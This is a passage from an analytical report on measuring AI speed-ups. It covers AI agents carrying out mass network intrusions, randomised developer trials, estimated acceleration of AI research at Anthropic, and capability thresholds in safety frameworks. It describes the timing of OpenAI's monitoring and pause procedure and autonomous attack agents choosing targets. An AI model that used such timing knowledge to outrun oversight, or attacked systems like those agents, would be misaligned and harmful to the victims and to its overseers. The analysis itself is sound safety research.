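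Attackers can also become much faster by reorganising their work. Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is over 1,300 times faster. It fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Mandiant did not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI.

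The evidence for an effect of AI is stronger in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 1.7 times as many exploited flaws per month. Google attributed the increase to rapid attacks using high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days.

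Part of that increase could come from a rise in disclosures, which gives attackers more published flaws to choose from even if they have not become faster. Comparing flaws of similar severity that were disclosed in the same way would help separate the two effects.

Case selection is another problem. The figures in *M-Trends* (Mandiant, 2026) come from Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks, so they leave out victims who never noticed the attack or who hired someone else to investigate. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts of zero-days may miss cases and can change as past incidents come to light.

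Recent averages also leave out slow attacks that haven't happened yet. Suppose that, of the flaws disclosed in a year that attackers eventually exploit, they exploit half 5 days after disclosure and the other half after 300 days. An analyst who averages these times a month after the year's last disclosure will miss many of the slow cases and report too short a time. This is the same error as averaging times only for people who finish a trial, and it makes the latest year look faster than earlier ones.

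Detailed accounts of AI attacks are probably unrepresentative too. Researchers could study exploit_agent because its server was exposed, and the agent that chose its own targets because it had accidentally published its files. More careful attackers leave fewer records, and they may be faster or slower.

In the PaperCut campaign, AI probably helped most with preparation, since ordinary scripts could already attack a long list of targets within seconds. The attacker studied the flaws, wrote the attack and tested it in under four hours. Nobody timed the same attacker without AI, so the size of the speed-up is unknown.

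### Defenders and their queues

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) lists several serious flaws that Microsoft found in its own software before attackers had used them, including some in Hyper-V, the part of Windows that runs virtual computers. Each discovery removes a possible zero-day, provided customers install the patch. But a count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

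The people who repair flaws have more trouble keeping up. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage. The maintainer had received about 20 security reports in ten years, then more than 40 in a month. About three quarters of the new reports contained something worth looking into. He used AI to sort them and draft repairs, but they still took a huge amount of his time. Official identifiers for flaws, which used to arrive in two or three days, were taking three to four weeks.

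The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, describes a similar problem in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). He says reports of flaws are better than ever, but he has to verify each one, write a patch, trace the flaw's history and explain it to users. If 40 reports arrive each month and he can handle 30, the backlog grows by ten a month, no matter how quickly AI finds the flaws.

Installing patches is slower still. According to xm4ch1ne, organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair serious web flaws, and this has improved little. If an organisation installs a patch on day 60 and attackers begin using the flaw on day 5, it is exposed for 55 days. If AI lets attackers begin on day 1, the exposure rises to 59 days. Installing the patch on day 10 would cut the exposure to 9 days, even against the faster attackers. For most organisations, faster patching would therefore matter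 more than the attackers' latest speed-up.

Defenders don't need to patch everything equally fast. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. Google's figures fit this, since the 141 exploited flaws were well under 1% of those disclosed over the same eight months. The hard part is identifying that small share within hours.

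Kutscher reports that organisations were the first to detect their own intrusions in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. But the median time that intruders remained undetected rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant thinks likely reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. In *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, Coker (2026) reports Microsoft's view that attackers now have the advantage. Detecting an intrusion after days does little to stop an attacker who can take over a network in minutes.

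### Old flaws on real networks

RAND's agent solved its challenges in under an hour, and AISI's models completed long attacks on simulated networks, but nobody was defending those systems. The PaperCut agents encountered hundreds of networks, only some of them well protected. Their results show how much a fast attack can achieve across ordinary organisations, which a laboratory test with a handful of targets can't measure.

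The attacker reached 395 organisations in two days using flaws that were already public and hacking tools that were free to download. Experts could have carried out every step without AI, so an evaluator who asked only whether AI had made a new attack possible would have found nothing to report. Google has also found what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that this discovery may have prevented a planned mass attack. The exploit may therefore have harmed nobody, even though it looks more like a new capability than the attack that relied on known flaws.

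Records like GreyNoise's would be more useful for estimating uplift if they also counted the targets agents failed to enter. If the PaperCut agents had attacked 500 organisations, 395 victims would mean most attempts succeeded. If they had attacked 40,000, the success rate would be about 1%, and the large number of victims would be due almost entirely to scale.

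## Measured and reported acceleration of software and AI research

Researchers can pay programmers to work with and without AI and time both, whereas they can't get criminals to repeat an attack without AI. This has allowed METR to run randomised trials of how much AI speeds up software development. The effect on AI research is harder to measure.

### Trials with software developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, with AI tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted 246 issues, such as bugs to fix, from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Those issues took 19% longer than the rest, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

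AI may still have helped on many of the issues. Each issue was timed only once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of them.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. Among the original developers, AI cut the time per task by 18%, a speed-up of about 1.2x, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

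METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide much of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If she withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers 70 hours of work and AI saves 10 of them, or about 14%.

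Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. As with other unfinished attempts, leaving these tasks out can make the speed-up look too small.

Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their hours. If someone works on two tasks during the same three hours and logs three hours for each, the trial counts six hours of work instead of three. Worker time and elapsed time had been nearly the same when developers used one chatbot for one task, but they differed when developers used agents.

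METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same task. Its later trial on a fixed research task avoided the recruitment problem by comparing a newer model with an older one, but that can't replace a comparison with working without AI.

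### What staff report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question.

The gap between speed and value exists partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours a week on work that AI doesn't affect and one hour using AI to build a chart viewer that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The same work would take 59 hours without AI, so her speed-up is about 1.5 times. But she would never have spent 20 hours on the viewer, and if it is only slightly useful, AI has added almost nothing to her research.

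Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

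Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about several models. For Opus 4.5, heavy users of AI reported a median twofold gain and a mean of more than threefold, according to *wunan's shortform*, whose author, wunan, doubts both numbers. Fewer than 20 people took part, so two or three very high answers could have produced most of the difference between the median and the mean. Anthropic later polled 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and in April 2026 reported from the results that staff were about four times as productive with AI.

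Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x figure meant. It could mean that AI was as useful as letting everyone think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. It could mean that AI was as useful as hiring three more people for every existing employee, which is worth much less because a larger team has to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, including tasks nobody needed done, such as building an unnecessary chart viewer.

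Redwood's own guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, which it admitted was imprecise. If it concluded the figure was 4, it would cut its estimate of the time until AI matches human researchers from five years to two and a half. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. It also wanted to hear from employees who understood the different meanings of uplift, even if they were not a representative sample.

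In May 2026, METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers. In its own survey report, METR suggested asking managers about their teams instead of people about themselves.

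### From more code to more research

Company records don't depend on people's impressions, which can be wrong. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this implies about research, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

He used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on more than one input. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and they now produce M times as much code but no more of anything else, their total output rises by a factor of

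M^β

If people spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumed that AI had no effect on reading, planning or writing, so the true gain could be higher.

The formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work, but changing that assumption has little effect on the gain. If coding is of little use without other work, researchers would switch to the other work as coding became faster. AI would then have had to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the gain is 2.75. If coding can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding. A speed-up of 4.8 would then be enough to produce the same amount of code, and the gain is 2.9.

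The main weakness of this estimate is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per issue when they could use AI. If half of the new code at Anthropic is padding, the eightfold increase becomes fourfold and the gain in research falls to a factor of 2. Staff may also write programs that are fun to build but contribute little. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5 after allowing for such problems.

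### From faster staff to faster progress

Researchers who work four times as fast do not make AI improve four times as fast. They still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips, and part of each new model's improvement comes simply from training it with more computing power. Redwood's formula accounts for both. If staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computing for experiments, the speed of research changes by a factor of

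R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress changes by a factor of

(2/3 × R) + 1/3

With L = 4 and no extra computing power, R is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood's guess of 1.55 for L would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's figure of 2.8 for researchers gives an R of about 1.8 and makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

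The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, with computing making up the rest. The survey's fourfold labour speed-up would make progress 1.3 times as fast with a labour exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast with 0.7.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a target rate of progress to the labour speed-up it would require. She assumed that labour and computing matter equally to research, so labour has to speed up by the square of any gain in research speed. For overall progress to double, research would have to go two to three times as fast and labour four to nine times as fast. She added that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

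| Basis of the estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, labour exponent of 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent of 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent of 0.3 | 21 |
| Cotra, when progress first doubles | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months at that pace | about 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood was very sceptical, since under its own formula a 40-fold labour speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may instead have meant that its survey overstates labour acceleration so much that only an answer of 40 would indicate a doubling of progress.

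AI could also help by choosing better experiments, so that researchers need less computing to reach a given result. In Redwood's formula, halving the computing needed is equivalent to doubling the computing available for experiments. Research would then go about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. This could happen even if nobody worked any faster, so a measure of the speed-up in worker time would not include the gain.

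### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to look at how quickly a company's models improve. This requires estimating how fast the models would have improved without AI, rather than how long a task would have taken without it.

On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

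The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this index after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before.

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

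Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. Anyone who looks only at public models may therefore learn about an acceleration late.

The index is also based mostly on tasks with clear answers, and progress on them may not carry over to ordinary research. METR's *Notes* describes a study of software fixes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

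#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

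Under Redwood's formula, staff would have to work roughly four to five times as fast to make progress at 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. That speed-up is about three times Redwood's guess for Mythos Preview. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff now informally estimate their own uplift at about 12-fold. A labour speed-up that large would nearly triple the rate of progress under the same formula. Staff may be overestimating their gains again, or new ideas may have become harder to find, as Cotra argues.

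If METR is right about the cause, its result is also evidence against the view that a shortage of chips stops faster labour from speeding up research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that labour and progress both sped up even though computing power grew no faster than before. He thinks this rules out the strongest form of this view, but that a shortage could still slow research later. He also attributes some of the recent progress to AI having become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

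Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have resolved the uncertainty.

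### A threshold defined by speed

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a capability threshold for AI research that a developer can reach in two ways. One is a conventional test of ability, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a test of acceleration, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two.

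The doubling is measured against progress without significant help from AI, and the new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which would be a much lower bar.

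Anthropic's public statements about the threshold changed quickly. Some appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, and in two later amendments.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI has sped up research significantly, but not yet twofold |
| 26 October | Original filing: Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
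| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR: progress is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

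The last two statements are compatible, because the card assesses one model and the amendment concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. They also show how much the choice of score matters, because Anthropic judged in the same card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. If Anthropic had used only that test of ability, it would have had no reason to declare the threshold met.

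METR thinks the threshold may have been crossed months earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of the August report was more reassuring than the private one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

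METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded from the public version in November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

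The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with progress well below or well above the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A policy with a sharp cut-off therefore also needs a rule for cases where the cut-off lies inside the margin of error. For example, it could treat the threshold as crossed once the upper end of the interval passes 2, which would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

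Measured research speed also lags behind actual speed. Suppose progress runs at the old rate for six months and then at 2.5 times that rate for six more. The average for the year is 1.75 times the old rate, so a company that uses a 12-month average would report less than a doubling, even though its current pace is more than double. The time between doing the research and testing the finished model adds to the delay.

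Anthropic's policy lets it avoid the lag by acting on what it expects. But outsiders can't easily check a threshold based on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's assessment. It has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans further security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic has not committed to following alone. On 12 November, two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate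 announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was still the August risk report. The policy Anthropic adopted in July remained in force.

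## Setting danger thresholds in units of time

Like Anthropic, OpenAI defines a capability threshold for AI research by speed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model is Critical for AI research if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of taking four weeks to make an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but it was still using the 2025 thresholds that September.

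### What current thresholds count

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets a threshold for the pace of AI research but doesn't give a number. The table sorts the two companies' thresholds, along with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, by what they measure.

| Threshold | Condition | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices get meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Who gains the ability |
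| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can run the whole laboratory process without people | New ability |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Scale |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | New ability |
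| OpenAI, AI research, High | The model is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every researcher, compared with 2024 | Amount of labour |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | New ability or time |
| Google DeepMind, biology and similar weapons | Actors with low to medium resources get enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Who gains the ability, and harm |
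| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Time |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, automation | The model can replace any team that improves AI, at about the same cost | New ability and cost |
| Anthropic, AI research | Progress at twice the baseline rate, or a model that can replace research staff at a competitive cost | Time, or new ability and cost |

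Only the AI research thresholds mention pace. In biology, Anthropic has pledged to identify models that "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons (quoted in Vaccaro et al.), a threshold that is also based on who gains the ability.

Under an earlier version of DeepMind's cyber threshold, a model qualified if it cut the overall cost or resources of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. A speed-up alone would seldom have been enough, because if labour makes up 80% of an attack's cost, reducing labour time to zero cuts the total only fivefold. The current wording refers to "additional expected harm", which is closer to what a safety team cares about, but no test measures it directly, so evaluators need a risk model to estimate harm from test results.

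The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers all three dangers but leaves developers to define their own risk levels, so a developer that wants a time threshold has to design one. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

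### Twice, three times or five times as fast

The pace thresholds for AI research are further apart than they look. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* surveyed forecasters about a third level, a threefold acceleration. The last column below uses Redwood Research's formula from the previous section, with its central guess for how much labour matters.

| Acceleration | Time for a year's progress at the old rate | Labour speed-up required |
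|---|---|---|
| Twofold (Anthropic) | 6 months | 5 |
| Threefold (METR's survey) | 4 months | 12 |
| Fivefold (OpenAI) | 2.4 months | 34 |

So a company could have doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, and still be far from OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI also requires the acceleration to last for several months, which means the threshold would be reached even later. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the condition. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator.

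OpenAI's unit of progress is also loose, because a company decides for itself what counts as a new generation. METR used "effective compute", which measures how much more computing power the old methods would need to match the new model. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. METR's threefold level is reached when effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance of this happening before 2029, and ten people with outstanding forecasting records gave 8%. But METR's definition relies on an imagined panel of experts to judge when two very different models perform equally well, so a company would need a practical substitute.

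OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the Astra model below High for AI research. The card's five tests cover skills such as training small models and finding 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours to days to resolve. None compares OpenAI's current pace with its pace in 2024. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that AI self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 card. Independent measurement is especially important for a pace threshold because only the company has the records needed to calculate its pace.

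### From speed to expected harm

The expected harm from one type of attack in a year is

H = N × A × p × D

where N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each one makes, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Speed mainly raises A. New ability mainly raises N and p.

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt ten break-ins a year, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $40 million. AI could increase it in several ways:

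| Change due to AI | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| Groups work twice as fast and make twice as many attempts | $80 million |
| Groups succeed 15% of the time | $60 million |
| 100 novices join in, with five attempts each and a 2% success rate | $60 million |
| All three | $140 million |

A speed-up matters least for an attack that few people can carry out and nobody plans to repeat. Suppose five people are able to make a biological weapon, each has a 2% chance of trying in a given year, and 5% of attempts succeed. That is one success every 200 years. Halving the work would hardly change the number of attempts, because these people wouldn't start a second attack just to use the time saved on the first. But if AI also enabled 500 novices who were equally likely to try and a tenth as likely to succeed, the two groups together would succeed about once every 18 years.

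How much speed can matter under a given framework also depends on how much damage the framework requires. OpenAI's thresholds are for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each victim lost $2 million, criminals would need 100,000 victims to cause $200 billion of damage. A government might worry about much smaller losses.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the French non-profit SaferAI, applies this kind of calculation to nine types of cyberattack. SaferAI divides each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimate how a model with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. SaferAI combines these estimates into a range by running repeated random simulations.

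The benchmarks mostly record which tasks a model solved, so the experts have to judge how much time the model would save. Measured times could replace some of that guesswork, but the damage estimate would still be rough. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. This kind of risk model is better for finding which factor AI changes most than for predicting the damage in dollars.

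### Patches and fixed delays

In a mass attack on a published flaw, elapsed time decides how many victims are left. Suppose the software maker publishes a patch, and owners then patch half of the remaining systems every 10 days. The share still unpatched after t days is

2^(−t/10)

An attacker whose exploit is ready on day 14 finds 38% of systems unpatched, while one whose exploit is ready on day 1 finds 93%. The second attacker is 14 times as fast and can reach about 2.4 times as many systems.

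The result of this formula depends on the number of days saved, not the ratio. Another 14-fold speed-up, from a day to under two hours, would raise the share only from 93% to 99.5%. An evaluator who reported both speed-ups as "14 times as fast" would hide how much their effects differ.

How much an attacker gains from speed also depends on how fast defenders patch. If owners took 50 days to patch half of the remaining systems, an attacker would find 82% unpatched on day 14 and 99% on day 1, so being faster would gain little. To limit an attacker to 38% on day 1, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining systems every 17 hours. AI may help defenders work faster. CSIS reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

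None of this applies to a zero-day, where the important change is that the attacker can find such a flaw at all. Until a patch exists, every system that runs the software is vulnerable, whether the attacker took two days or two months to write the exploit.

AI speedups matter much less when fixed delays take up most of a project, as they do in many laboratories. Suppose a secret weapons project takes 12 months, and the police have a 5% chance of discovering it each month. The project has a 54% chance of staying secret until the end. If AI made the whole project 14 times as fast, that chance would rise to 96%. If nine of the 12 months were waiting that AI couldn't shorten, the project would still take about nine months and one week, and the chance would rise only to 62%.

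### Choosing the number

The patching example supports stating cyber thresholds in hours or days, measured against how fast defenders act. OpenAI's monitoring procedure gives one such response time. Its system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the model. The agents in the PaperCut campaign took between 5 and 144 minutes to gain full control of a network, so some of those attacks would have finished before staff following OpenAI's procedure were expected to pause the model. A developer with this procedure could reasonably set its threshold at an attack time of under an hour.

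AI research has no patching rate to compare with, so a ratio to a fixed year makes more sense. But absolute time still shows whether safety work can keep up. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it was 25 days later, on 1 September. If a generation of models took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, the next model would arrive almost as soon as OpenAI finished classifying the last one.

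A time threshold needs to specify whose time it measures. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, and to consider attackers from novices to the most advanced groups. The natural choice for measuring speedup is someone who can already do the task, because novices often can't finish it without AI, which leaves no baseline time to compare against.

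A danger threshold such as "under two days" should also specify how many copies of the model can run and at what cost. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 helper agents. If all the helpers ran throughout, they did over 1,800 hours of work between them. If they ran only briefly, an attacker could do the same with far less computing power. For one of its exploit benchmarks, OpenAI limited tokens but not elapsed time, which measures efficiency well but doesn't show whether an attacker would finish before the flaw was patched.

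Suppose the danger threshold is a fivefold speed-up and a trial measures a threefold one. If everyone finishes and times vary between people as much as they do in METR's data, a trial with eight people in each group would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.8, which includes the threshold. With 40 people in each group, the interval would be about 2.1 to 4.3, which rules out a fivefold speed-up.

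Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field, missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend that developers claim safety only if the whole interval lies within limits set in advance; a statistically insignificant difference is not enough. Small trials would then trigger the threshold more often, which gives developers a reason to run larger ones. OpenAI followed a similar principle with Astra in August, when it tightened security and paused some work before reaching a firm conclusion.

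**Warning time.** A developer also needs time to build safeguards before a model crosses the threshold. DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can adjust them if progress speeds up. If the measured quantity doubles every T months and the developer needs L months' notice, the warning level should be

threshold ÷ 2^(L/T)

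Suppose a developer needs six months' notice before a model reaches a threshold based on the cyber time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, the warning level would be 59% of the threshold. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the warning level would be 41%. A developer who kept the 59% level while horizons grew at the faster rate would get three and a half months' notice.

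Extrapolating from older models can miss a sudden jump in capability, so developers also need to test each new model. On a set of 22 hacking challenges, almost all based on zero-days, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Astra solved ten. As a cheaper first check, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using data from earlier trials. A developer would then run a human trial as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. But the prediction is least reliable when a new model is very different from those in the earlier trials, which is when a warning matters most.

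### Objections to time thresholds

In cyber, the speed at which defenders detect attacks and patch vulnerabilities provides at least a rough danger threshold for AI speed-up. In other fields, a developer can base the threshold on how much expected harm it will accept. If it would accept at most a 50% increase in expected harm, and the speed-up changes only the number of attempts, the limit is a speed-up of 1.5. Critics can object that speed has no natural danger line, because nothing special happens between a threefold and a fourfold speed-up, whereas someone either can or can't make a weapon. A limit based on expected harm does depend on contestable assumptions, but writing them down lets outsiders challenge them.

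Thresholds for new abilities are also less clear-cut than they appear. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber refers to "hardened" systems without defining them precisely. OpenAI's experts concluded that Astra could break into hardened software. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw it exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target. Both may be right, since they used different targets.

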